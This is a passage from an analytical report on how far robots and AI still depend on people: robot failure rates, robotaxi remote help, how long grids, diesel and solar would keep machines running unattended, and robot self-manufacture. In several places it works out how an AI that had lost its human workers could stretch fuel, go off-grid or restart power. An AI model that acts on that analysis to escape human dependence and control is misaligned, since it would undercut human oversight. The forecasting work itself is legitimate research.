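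Robots can fail much less often when everything they handle is the same shape. The tape-library robots averaged more than half a million exchanges before a critical failure. That figure may leave out minor stops, but it suggests that a failure rate of one in 45,000 is achievable when the work is predictable enough.

### Six robots in a convenience store

A store is much less predictable. At 10 a.m. on November 2, 2026, AGIBOT put six G2 robots to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store that was open to customers, and broadcast the shift live on video. The robots made coffee, served hot food, fetched orders, restocked shelves, cleared tables and greeted people. Invited testers made the work harder by putting obstacles in the robots' way and shaking a container while a robot was trying to pick up food from it, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at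 a convenience store* (2026).

AGIBOT reported 1,730 completed tasks, but 683 of these were greetings. The other five robots completed the remaining 1,047, or about nine each per hour. One of AGIBOT's factory robots could load that many tablets in about six hours, so the store trial tested whether the robots could handle varied tasks much more than how many they could complete.

Four of the six robots passed what AGIBOT called their probation, including the one serving hot food, which occasionally dropped a corn cob. The robot that patrolled and restocked the shelves failed because it was too slow to notice what needed doing. The cleaning robot found a full trash can during the night, left its planned route and went out of the store.

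The full trash can is an exception with a lasting cause, because retrying doesn't empty it. The robot also made the problem worse by wandering off. If it had stopped beside the can, a person or another robot could have dealt with the can and restarted the first robot without having to search for it.

Ren told Gasgoo that AGIBOT tracked how often people took over, how long the robots took to recover from problems and how much of the time the system was available. Those figures would be more informative than the number of coffees. TechSpot points out that the published account does not specify whether the robots needed human help, maintenance or charging breaks during the 24 hours.

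### Remote and roadside help for robotaxis

Driverless taxis work far from their operators' staff, so the companies provide help in three ways. In remote advice, a person looks at the car's situation on a screen and answers a question about it. In remote driving, the person controls the car. In the third, someone goes to the car and deals with the problem in person.

Waymo's remote agents mainly advise its cars. In a letter quoted by Futurism, the company says agents respond to specific requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their suggestions. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The agent sends a prompt that moves the car at 2 miles an hour, but does not steer it.

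Tesla's remote workers occasionally drive its cars, at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says this can avoid a wait for a first responder or Tesla employee to recover the car, in a reply quoted in techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). But remote driving cannot shut a door that a passenger has left ajar, so Waymo pays delivery drivers to do it.

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides per agent-hour. The average ride therefore took less than two minutes of an agent's time, and perhaps far less, since agents also spend time waiting for requests. This average does not show how often the cars need advice, because a ten-second answer on every ride takes as much time as a ten-minute problem on one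 ride in 60. It also leaves out the people who go to the cars in person.

A fleet that rarely needs help can still depend heavily on having enough people available for dangerous peaks in demand. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked an agent to confirm, and that the agents fell behind because so many requests came in at once. If 1,000 cars asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to reach the last car.

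Remote advice is probably the easiest of the three forms of help for AI to take over, because it requires judgment and a network connection but no physical presence. An AI that understood traffic as well as Waymo's agents do could respond to the cars' requests itself. In-person visits are harder to eliminate, so they matter more to how long AI systems will depend on people.

Public data is poor even on the help that people give remotely. In February, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven operators of driverless cars and trucks 14 questions about their remote assistance, including one, according to his office, about how often people intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that all seven companies replied, but according to techyes, Markey complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" over the refusal to say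 how often remote staff step in.

Even published counts can mislead. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements (occasions when the automated system stopped driving) over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The letter says the reason for the gap is unclear. The two figures may cover different events, much as mean time between failures (MTBF) leaves out operator assists to a chip-making machine.

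### Whether the need will fade

Xiaomi's results support the view that robots will soon need very little help. If the failure rate at its assembly station kept falling to a fifth of its level every four months, it would drop from one in 50 to one in 45,000 by about the end of 2027. If the robots also got better at recovering from failures themselves, they could go a month without help before then.

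The main reason to doubt this extrapolation is that engineers tend to fix the most common causes of failure first. Suppose a robot's remaining failures have 1,000 different causes, each occurring once in a million cycles. Together they stop the robot once in 1,000 cycles, and fixing ten of them prevents only 1 percent of the stops. Lee saw something similar in Waymo's long struggle to get from 99 percent to 99.99 percent. The general-purpose robots Cotra expects might avoid this problem, because a robot that understood what a trash can was for could also deal with a full laundry basket. The cleaning robot in Shanghai could not yet generalize in this way.

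Even very low failure rates may not remove the need for people at a workplace. If ten robots at a remote mine each have an unrecovered failure once in 10,000 cycles of 84 seconds, one of them will get stuck about once a day. Clearing the problem may take only five minutes, but somebody has to live close enough to do it. If the robots became ten times more reliable, the mine would need five minutes of help every ten days, but it would still need a person within reach. This fits Lee's argument that scattered work takes many more people than one would expect from its total hours. The person could live farther away if the mine could tolerate a longer wait, and might not be needed at all if the other nine robots could free the stuck one.

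A failure rate low enough that robots rarely need human help can still be far too high for robots that get none. A robot that works nonstop and has one unrecovered failure in 45,000 cycles needs a few minutes of attention every six weeks or so, and its owner could reasonably regard it as nearly independent. Without that attention, a fleet of 10,000 such robots would have about 5,000 still running after 30 days and about two after a year. An AI that had lost its human workers would have a year at most to find another way to free stuck robots.

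Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, advises buyers to ask a robot's maker for its exception log, which records how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices. The most useful figure for forecasting would be the number of on-site visits per 1,000 robot-hours, reported each year for the same fleet doing the same work. Companies would have to report visits separately from remote help and say what each visitor did. If visits fell as fast as requests for advice, the need for people nearby would probably fade within the ten years Cotra forecasts. If requests for advice fell almost to zero while visits leveled off, Lee's longer forecast would look more likely.

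Senator Markey's office says he has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is working on a law to restrict the use of remote operators. His questions concern remote assistance, so even complete answers could leave out help given in person, such as a driver coming to shut a vehicle's door.

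## How long electricity, fuel and charging would last

Even a robot that never got stuck would stop within hours without electricity. Many robots can now recharge themselves, but their chargers still depend on people to keep the electricity supply running. If everyone stopped work at once, most of a large grid would probably lose power within days, perhaps within a day. Backup generators and off-grid solar panels could keep a much smaller number of machines running for longer.

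### How robots recharge

Full-size humanoid robots across the industry typically run for two to four hours, according to the Chinese robot maker UBTECH (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four hours*, 2026). Boston Dynamics (2026) lists four hours for its Atlas humanoid, or two with heavy lifting, and Figure lists five hours for its Figure 03. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists about 90 minutes for the smaller, four-legged Spot, which then needs about two hours on its dock to recharge fully. If Spot had to wait for its own battery to recharge, it could work only about 43 percent of the time.

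Swapping batteries avoids most of the wait for recharging. UBTECH's Walker S2 carries two batteries, so it can run on one while it replaces the other. According to heise online's *Working 24/7*, a battery lasts two hours when walking or about four when working in place, and takes up to 90 minutes to recharge. UBTECH says the robot swaps a battery within three minutes. Atlas also changes its own battery in three minutes. With a charged spare always ready, an Atlas doing heavy work could work about 98 percent of the time, not counting the walk to the battery station.

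According to Figure, its robot charges wirelessly by stepping onto a stand and taking in 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet. This avoids the metal pads that people have to clean on some mobile robots. Agility's Digit docks itself to charge, and the company wants the next version to work more than 20 hours a day with rapid charging (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*).

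The longest public demonstration began in May 2026, when Figure broadcast its robots sorting packages. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that the company planned an eight-hour run and extended it past 24 hours after seeing no failures. Noqta (2026) reports that three robots taking turns to charge eventually passed 200 hours and about 250,000 packages. At five hours of operation per charge, 200 hours takes about 40 recharges. The numbers come from Figure, but if they are right, ordinary charging no longer needs a person.

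Keeping the batteries working is harder. An Atlas that ran nonstop on four-hour batteries would need about 2,200 swaps a year. If one swap in 1,000 jammed, the robot would get stuck about twice a year. With one spare, each battery would go through about 1,100 charges a year, and lithium-ion batteries commonly lose a fifth of their capacity after 1,000 to 2,000 charges. The fleet would need new batteries from a factory every year or two.

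The robots themselves use little electricity. Ubergizmo's *Samsung's New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026) describes a planned humanoid whose batteries hold up to 1.6 kilowatt-hours and run it for two to four hours, which implies a draw of 400 to 800 watts. A million such robots would use less than one large nuclear reactor produces. Grid failure is therefore a greater danger to them than a shortage of generating capacity.

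### Why a grid can fail in seconds

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power plants have to produce very nearly what customers use at every moment. In most plants a heavy spinning generator turns in step with all the others, at a speed that matches the grid's frequency of 60 cycles a second in North America or 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from their own motion and slow down:

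rate of frequency fall = f × (shortfall ÷ total output) ÷ 2H

Here f is the normal frequency and H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the whole grid, often about four. If a North American grid lost 5 percent of its supply, the frequency would fall by about 0.4 hertz each second. If no other plant responded, it would take less than a second and a half to reach around 59.5 hertz, where automatic switches start cutting off customers.

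When a power plant fails, automatic controls at other plants raise their output within seconds, faster than any person could act. Operators do the slower work of forecasting demand, starting and stopping plants, rerouting power around broken lines, keeping the voltage within limits and replacing reserves after a failure. A grid without operators might therefore keep running after losing one plant, but with less spare capacity if a second failed.

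When one power plant trips, or shuts down automatically, it can cause other plants to trip too, because the missing power has to come from elsewhere over lines that may already be close to their limits. If a line overloads and disconnects, the remaining lines have to carry its power. Protective switches also disconnect plants when the frequency or voltage goes outside a safe range, which protects the machines but makes the shortage worse. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 500 generating units at 265 plants shut down within a few hours, although the control rooms had their usual staff.

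### An engineer's estimate for each kind of plant

The most detailed estimate of how long an unattended grid would last comes from the newspaper column The Straight Dope. A reader asked how long the electricity would stay on after a zombie apocalypse, and the answer came from SDStaff Una, a contributor who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms. The estimates below assume that the staff disappear within a few hours.

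| Plant | What would stop it | Run time without people |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Unanswered alarms, empty fuel bunkers | 12 to 18 hours for many plants |
| Gas, with a steam turbine added | Complicated controls, loss of gas pressure | A day or two |
| Gas turbine alone | Loss of gas pressure | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear | A fault, or a step that requires an operator | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment failure | Days or weeks |

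Coal plants do worst partly because bulldozers have to push the coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor. Full bunkers above the burners hold enough for 8 to more than 24 hours, but if some bunkers hold less than others, a plant's output could fall after two to four hours. Una also estimates that a coal plant has a critical alarm every one to three hours. If half of all coal plants tripped within 15 hours, and alarms came every two hours, each unanswered alarm would have roughly a 9 percent chance of stopping the plant. Ignoring one alarm would usually do no immediate harm, but alarms are so frequent that a plant could not run for long if all of them were ignored.

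Gas turbines run well by themselves. Una worked at a plant where they ran for three days at a time while operators did little except lower the output at night and raise it in the morning. But most gas plants store little or no fuel on site, and the experts Una consulted thought pipelines in most regions would keep their pressure for only one to three days. Some pipeline equipment also needs electricity, so a power failure could cut off gas to plants that could otherwise have helped restore power.

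The grid would fail long before its most durable plants did. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, much of the system would be unstable within 12, and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. A few areas near hydroelectric dams might keep their power, but hardly any sites would still have it after a week. The commenter who told Byrnes that an AI on the grid would lose power within two weeks allowed more time than this.

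Electricity would last much longer if operators had advance warning. Una expects that they would split the grid into islands, so that one failing plant could not bring down the rest, and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. Coal plants have an average of 45 to 60 days' fuel on hand, which might last six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year before refueling. These figures assume that some operators remain, but an AI that planned to lose its workers could make many of the same preparations.

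### How the estimate has aged

This is an informed guess about an older power system, in which coal supplied about 51 percent of US electricity. Coal now supplies roughly a sixth, gas about two-fifths, and wind and solar together nearly a fifth. Losing coal plants early would therefore do less damage today, and losing gas pressure would do more.

Automation has improved too. Software adjusts many plants' output every few seconds and sends new production targets every few minutes. Wind and solar farms need no fuel deliveries and usually have nobody on site. Grid batteries can respond to a sudden shortage in a fraction of a second, but most hold only two to four hours' supply at full power. They could cover an evening's peak but could not replace a failed gas network through the night. Evenings would be dangerous for an unattended grid because other plants have to start as solar output falls,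 and some still need a person to start them.

Demand would also fall. Worldwide electricity use was typically about 10 percent lower during the 2020 pandemic, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and a complete withdrawal of labor would idle far more factories and offices. Lower demand would save fuel and leave more plants in reserve, but lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage, which can also cause a blackout. In mild weather, today's grid might last several days without operators, but it could also fail on the first evening. Una's estimate is too rough to rule out either.

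### What happened in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to excessive voltage and calls it the first of its kind. Generators in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, removing 355 megawatts. Another 727 megawatts were lost in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second after that. These losses equaled less than 8 percent of Spain's demand, but according to Digital Substation the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada disconnection.

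The generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, which made more generators disconnect. Automatic systems cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, but this could not stop a cascade driven by rising voltage.

Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Earlier, operators had followed an established procedure to calm oscillations in the grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that this made the high voltage worse.

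The blackout shows that an apparently secure grid can collapse before anyone could intervene. It is poor evidence that grids need people every minute, since the grid was fully staffed and some of the staff's actions contributed to the failure. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the experts want automation to replace manual switching, which may make Spain's grid less dependent on quick human action. UKERC puts the worldwide number of major outages at one or two a year, so a typical staffed grid goes many years between collapses. If Una is even roughly right about unattended grids, operators prevent a great many blackouts.

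### How few people a power plant can manage with

In 2020, an American trade association told utilities to prepare for up to 40 percent of their employees being absent, according to Electrical Contractor. EPRI gives 40 percent absence among control-room operators as an example of an earlier threshold for housing essential staff at or near a plant, and 20 percent among technicians who look after instruments and controls.

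Some utilities acted well before they reached these thresholds. They put two shifts of workers in hotels or camping trailers for 14 days, while two more shifts waited at home to replace them. Every plant EPRI describes counted its operators as essential, but some kept only a minimal crew of mechanics, electricians and chemical technicians on site, with the rest on call. Office staff worked from home. Grid control centers made similar arrangements. New York's grid operator moved four teams into its control facilities in March 2020, with catering staff to feed them.

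These precautions show that managers were unwilling to run plants without operators, but they don't show that the machines would have stopped. They also show that a plant can run for weeks with a small, isolated crew if other people bring food and fuel. This somewhat supports the view that an AI could manage with fewer workers than the industry employs, though postponed repairs would eventually need the absent mechanics.

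The rules for reactors are stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a conventional plant with one operating reactor to have at least four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior, and to keep one operator at the controls at all times. If the operators left, the reactor would keep running until a fault or a drifting measurement triggered its automatic protection, which fits Una's estimate of days rather than hours. If the surrounding grid failed first, the reactor would normally shut down, and diesel generators would have to power its cooling pumps.

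Many hydroelectric stations and solar farms run with nobody on site. Staff in a distant control room watch several of them at once, and technicians visit to clear debris from water intakes, replace electronics or cut back vegetation. An AI could plausibly take over the control room long before robots could make the visits. The only people these plants still needed might then be a few traveling crews, as long as the communications links kept working.

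### Backup generators and fuel

When the grid fails, batteries power a data center for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and many operators store enough fuel for one to three days. After that they depend on deliveries, so a strike by fuel drivers during a long outage could shut a data center down within a week. A generator burns about 0.07 gallons of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a data center drawing 100 megawatts would need roughly 7,000 gallons an hour, or 19 tanker trucks a day.

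An AI could make a data center's fuel last much longer by switching off most of its chips. The usual three days' supply at 100 megawatts would last about 300 days at 1 megawatt, which is enough to run and cool several hundred chips. Diesel generators typically need an oil change every 250 to 500 hours, but a center this large might have 40 generators. Running them one at a time, for 250 hours each, would provide power for more than a year before any was overdue. Stored diesel slowly deteriorates, and somebody or something would have to fix leaks and failed pumps, so 300 days is an upper limit.

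SDStaff Una advised a survivor to collect gasoline generators and a few dozen tanker trucks, which could power a house for years. Capable robots could do the same, but diesel would be a better choice because untreated gasoline often goes stale within a year.

Backup power also has to cover communications. In ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, a panel member said that telecommunications should last at least 24 hours in a widespread outage. Without them, operators could not control robots or power plants remotely, even if the machines at both ends still had electricity.

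### Solar power without the grid

Most home solar systems shut off in a blackout, even in full sun. An ordinary inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current, matches its output to the grid's voltage and frequency and cannot work without them. Safety standards also require it to disconnect within about two seconds, so that it cannot electrify a line that a repair crew believes is safe. To run without the grid, a system needs an inverter that can set voltage and frequency itself, a switch that separates it from the grid, and usually a battery.

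The solar panels needed to run one AI chip would fit on a large roof. A chip that draws a kilowatt uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt panel in a fairly sunny place produces about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day, so the chip needs at least 14 panels, plus about 16 kilowatt-hours of battery storage for darkness and weak light. A humanoid working around the clock would need another 6 to 11 panels, based on Samsung's figures. Energy losses and cooling would increase the requirements for both the chip and the humanoid. The AI in Byrnes's thought experiment would therefore need much more than one ordinary panel to run all day.

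Bad weather would be harder to handle than an average day. If solar output fell to a fifth of normal for five days, running the chip at full power would take nearly 100 kilowatt-hours of stored energy. An AI could slow down or pause until sunlight returned, which a hospital or a steel mill cannot do.

A solar power system with batteries could run for years with little attention. Panels typically lose about half a percent of their output a year, so after 30 years they would still produce about 86 percent of their original output. Batteries designed for daily use often last 10 to 15 years, and inverters last about as long. The inverter is the part most likely to fail early and stop the system, but a robot that could replace a failed inverter with a spare might keep the system running for decades. The robot would also have to clean the panels and repair storm damage.

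The same approach could work on a larger scale. Running a 100-megawatt data center on solar alone would take about 400 megawatts of panels at a good site and at least 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries. Companies have already built solar farms and battery sites of this size, so an AI company could buy them and stop relying on the grid before robots were able to run a grid. But the site would have hundreds or thousands of inverters, and some would fail every month. It could keep running for a while despite these failures, but would eventually need regular repairs.

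### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators begin with black-start units, typically hydroelectric or gas plants that can start from their own batteries or a small generator. One of these energizes a line to a larger plant, which can then start. Operators reconnect customers in blocks small enough that the sudden demand does not stall the generators. The plants and customers connected this way form an island of working grid. Before operators can join two islands, they have to match their frequency, voltage and timing.

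Spain had eight such islands by 15:30 on the day of its blackout, three hours after the collapse. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that some black-start attempts failed at first and some lines tripped repeatedly. Operators also struggled to communicate with local distribution companies and large customers. They finished restoring the Portuguese transmission system at 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout, and the Spanish one at 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours.

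Connections to France and Morocco supplied power from grids that were still running, and crews could go to equipment that did not respond. Survivors of a wider collapse would lack both kinds of help. Operators have to restore power quickly because substations rely on batteries to run their switches and communications during a blackout, and these often last less than a day. Once the batteries are flat, someone has to take a generator to each substation before operators can control it remotely.

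AI could probably learn to plan a restart, since the decisions depend on measurements and known physics. The site visits are a harder problem, especially when a black-start unit fails to start for a reason its sensors do not show. The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout recommended testing these units every three years, according to Digital Substation. An AI that lost its workers and then the grid would have to get the units running without a technician. Restarting would be much easier if even one small island of the grid had kept running. After the 2003 blackout, operators used a surviving island of nearly 6,000 megawatts in western New York to restart the surrounding system.

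### How to test the estimates

Utilities could improve on Una's guess without shutting down any real equipment. Grid operators and nuclear plants already train their staff on simulators. They could start a simulation under ordinary conditions, leave the controls alone and record when the system failed, then repeat the test with different weather, demand and equipment faults. A thousand runs would show whether a collapse on the first day is likely or just possible. The simulators would need to include gas pipelines and communications, or they would miss some of the most likely causes of a collapse.

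Engineers could use control-room records as a check, estimating for each operator action whether the plant would have tripped without it, and how soon. Una's figure of one critical alarm every one to three hours comes from experience at coal plants, and similar counts for modern gas plants and battery sites would show how much automation has changed the rate. A company could test solar power directly by building an isolated site with a few chips and robots, keeping people out and measuring how long it ran.

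## How far robots build robots, and where the parts come from

An isolated solar site would stop for good once its last spare inverter failed, unless something could make another. A robot fleet would likewise stop once it ran out of spare gears, magnets or chips, unless something could make more. In the most automated plants, robots do much of the work of making components and some of the final assembly. People still run nearly all the mines and refineries that supply the raw materials, although driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines. When a humanoid maker announces that its robots build robots, it usually means that they carry parts to the people and simpler machines that do the assembly.

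### Arms that help build arms

FANUC says its robots do every step in making servo amplifiers, the units that power the motors in an arm's joints. They mount the circuit boards, fit the cooling fans and test the finished product. In the robot factory, completed arms travel automatically to a test area and run there continuously before FANUC ships them, but the company does not describe automatic assembly of the arms. In its machine-tool plant, people assemble spindles alongside collaborative robots, which are designed to work safely near people.

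FANUC also makes many of the parts. Its headquarters site has factories for motors, machining, pressing, die casting and painting, and FANUC reports long hours of continuous machining with nobody present. A machining factory it opened in June 2024 also automates jobs that normally bring a person back to the machine, such as changing the jaws that grip a part in a lathe and refilling the cutting fluid. FANUC still designed the building with its workers in mind.

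No humanoid maker has approached the scale of these plants. The International Federation of Robotics' *fanuc produces 750000th robot* reported that FANUC made about 8,000 robots a month and used thousands of robots to help build its products. China made 12,800 humanoids in all of 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. China made 556,000 industrial robots that year.

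ABB called its robot factory in Shanghai "fully automated" when it opened, but its plans for the factory had people working closely with its YuMi robots on small parts, with software to keep the people safe. Mobile robots carry parts between separate assembly cells, and Motion and Mechatronics' *ABB Opens State-Of-The-Art Robotics Mega Factory in Shanghai* lists screwdriving, assembling and material handling among the robots' tasks. Yaskawa also uses its own robot arms to make motors and robots in Japan.

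None of the three companies publishes a full count of the tasks people still do. People in such plants typically share the assembly of small parts with robots. They also route cables, investigate units that fail a test, maintain the production machines and set them up for new models. Cables are difficult for robots because they change shape when gripped, so the position of the loose end varies.

### Figure's factory and its 2025 promise

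In March 2025 Figure introduced BotQ, a factory in California with a planned first-generation capacity of 12,000 humanoids a year. The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025) describes the company's plan for humanoids to help build other humanoids, starting later that year, by carrying materials between stations and assembling key components.

By April 2026 BotQ had delivered more than 350 Figure 03 robots. Figure says it raised its production rate from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It has demonstrated the hourly rate but not shown that it can sustain it. Building 350 robots at that rate would take about two weeks, so most of them must have been built more slowly. Even running around the clock at one robot an hour, the factory would make about 8,800 a year, well short of 12,000.

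The line has more than 150 networked workstations and over 50 inspection points. Its first-pass yield, the share of robots that pass the final tests without rework, was above 80 percent and improving weekly. At 80 percent and one robot an hour, about five robots a day would need somebody to find and fix a fault. The battery line's yield was 99.3 percent. In manufacturing, finished products commonly have a lower yield than their components, since a fault in any component can make the whole product fail.

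Figure does not say how many people work at the stations, or whether any humanoids do. It says its finished robots go to internal research, data collection, learning housework and developing commercial uses, and does not mention building robots. The documented automation uses ordinary machines, such as a robotic tool that greases the gearboxes and a robot that tests battery cells and loads them into packs. Figure may have tried humanoids on the line without publicizing it, but there is no public evidence that it kept its 2025 promise.

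Figure assembles its own actuators (the motor-and-gear units that move the joints), hands and batteries, but it buys parts from hundreds of suppliers. The Robot Report mentions motor winding, flexible screens and precise optics among the processes that require outside expertise. Figure also replaced much of its slow machining with molding and casting. Some parts that took more than a week to machine now take under 20 seconds, but each needs a complex steel mold. This makes large numbers of robots much cheaper to build. It would suit an AI cut off from its suppliers less well, because each mold makes only one part, whereas a general-purpose machine tool can make thousands of different ones.

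### Optimus and Walker in their makers' factories

In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. The robots there were mainly for learning. Widely repeated claims that more than a thousand were working on Tesla's production lines did not come from the company.

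In July Musk told investors on a call that everything on Tesla's Optimus robot was new and that "there is no supply chain" for it. Tesla could buy mirrors and windshields for its cars from existing suppliers, but for Optimus it had to develop suppliers or make the parts itself. By October it had begun early production in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk expected to need at least another year to reach that rate. The hands and custom gears were still causing trouble, and Musk wanted to be sure a robot would not wear out after a month. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks, but has not announced that any will build other robots.

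UBTech has gone further in putting humanoids to work in its own factory, although its robots are slow. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) quotes its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, as saying that the Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. To match a person's eight-hour shift, a robot would need 16 hours at 50 percent productivity and almost 27 hours at 30 percent, so at the lower rate one robot could not replace one worker. MERICS's *UBTech* gives the company's target as 80 percent by 2027.

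In September UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, under the slogan "using robots to build robots". Humanoids and other UBTech robots there unstack boxes, carry materials and load them, according to *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026), a Shenzhen news report based partly on company material. In final assembly, the plant uses collaborative arms, lifting aids, driverless carts and rotating work platforms. The company calls the arrangement human-machine collaboration, so people evidently still take part.

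The plant is designed to finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace it could make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, less than a year of single shifts. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, so the plant would have to tighten more than three screws a second. An automated system feeds the screws and controls the force, but it is unclear from the report how often a person holds the tool. In late November UBTech announced the Walker S3, with half as many screws, two-thirds fewer wiring bundles and 40 percent less assembly complexity, according to 凤凰网's *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (2026). Simplifying the robot may help automate its assembly as much as giving the assembling robots better hands.

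Liuzhou is the best evidence so far that humanoids do some useful work in making humanoids, but carrying boxes is probably the easiest job to give them, and wheeled carts could do much of it. In August a UBTech vice president, Jiao Jichao, said that nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous, reliable and long-running robots on a large scale (第一财经's *具身智能迎来落地关键期，竞争转向“拼大脑”“拼体系化能力* (2026)). Under Cotra's forecast, specialized machines could do the assembly instead of humanoids, but machines of some kind would also have to make the parts.

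### Why 95 percent closure can produce no robots

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath edited its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. A 100-ton "seed" would land, mine the lunar soil, turn it into parts and build a second factory in about a year. The designers had to ask whether the factory could make every kind of part, and enough of each, fast enough. A factory that can make motors still falls short if each new robot needs 30 and it can make only ten in the time available.

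Closure by weight answers none of these questions. A Walker S3 weighs 59.3 kilograms. A factory with 95 percent closure by weight could make about 56 kilograms of it, including the frame, covers and wiring. The missing 3 kilograms might include all the chips and bearings, and without them the rest would never move. The number of complete robots the factory could build depends on whichever missing part runs out first:

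robots = min(s₁/n₁, s₂/n₂, …)

Here s₁ is the stock of the first missing part, n₁ is the number each robot needs, and so on. If the factory has 300,000 bearings and each robot needs 100, it can build at most 3,000 robots. If the factory also learned to make the covers, closure by weight would rise, but the limit would still be 3,000 robots.

The large number of parts in a robot makes shortages more likely. Musk has said Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports his comment that output depends on the weakest link in the supply chain. If each part had a 99.99 percent chance of being in stock on a given day, independently of the others, Tesla would have all 10,000 on only 37 percent of days.

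Companies sometimes use the language of closure to describe national self-reliance. UBTech says over 93 percent of the Walker S3's supply chain is Chinese, but does not specify whether that is by cost, weight or number of parts. This is not closure in the NASA study's sense, because people still do the work, as they did at Ford's River Rouge complex.

To be fully self-sufficient, a robot factory must also make the machines that make its parts. For example, a grinding machine that finishes bearings contains precise bearings that eventually wear out. An AI could do without human-supplied bearings only if it could make ones good enough for the next grinding machine. If each generation of bearings were slightly less precise than the last, the factory would eventually be unable to make usable robots.

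### Precision gears

Many robot joints use a strain wave gear, which gives a large reduction in speed with almost no free play. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside, pressing the teeth into a rigid ring at two opposite points. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. The cup bends twice with each turn of the plug, so its maker needs very good steel, careful heat treatment and accurate teeth to keep it from cracking.

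A modern humanoid uses 20 to 40 of these gears and a similar number of simpler planetary gears, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The same source puts the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems' share of the world market at 80 to 85 percent. Another Japanese company, Nabtesco, supplies about 60 percent of the reduction gears for medium and large robot joints.

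This concentration is starting to weaken. Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker, has reached about 10 percent of the market for strain wave gears within a few years and is investing in capacity for another million a year. At 20 to 40 gears each, that would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids a year. Chinese authorities expect the country's humanoid output to pass 100,000 in 2026, but many cheaper humanoids need fewer strain wave gears because they mainly use planetary gears. Leaderdrive's rise suggests that a newcomer can learn to make precision gears in years rather than decades, although it had customers, experienced people, and suppliers of steel and machine tools.

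### Rare-earth magnets

Strong magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron let a small motor lift a heavy arm. To make them, refinery workers dissolve the ore and separate its chemically similar metals in hundreds of stages. Other factories alloy the neodymium with iron and boron, grind the alloy to a fine powder, line up the grains in a magnetic field, then press and bake them. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help the magnet keep its strength when the motor gets hot.

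Interesting Engineering puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 69 percent and of magnet processing at roughly 90 percent. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare-earth metals, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. It announced much wider controls in October and suspended them for a year in November. Tesla had aimed to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 but reportedly built only a few hundred. Humanoid Guide cites an analysis that gives the April restrictions as one reason. Delays in designing the hand were another, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions mattered.

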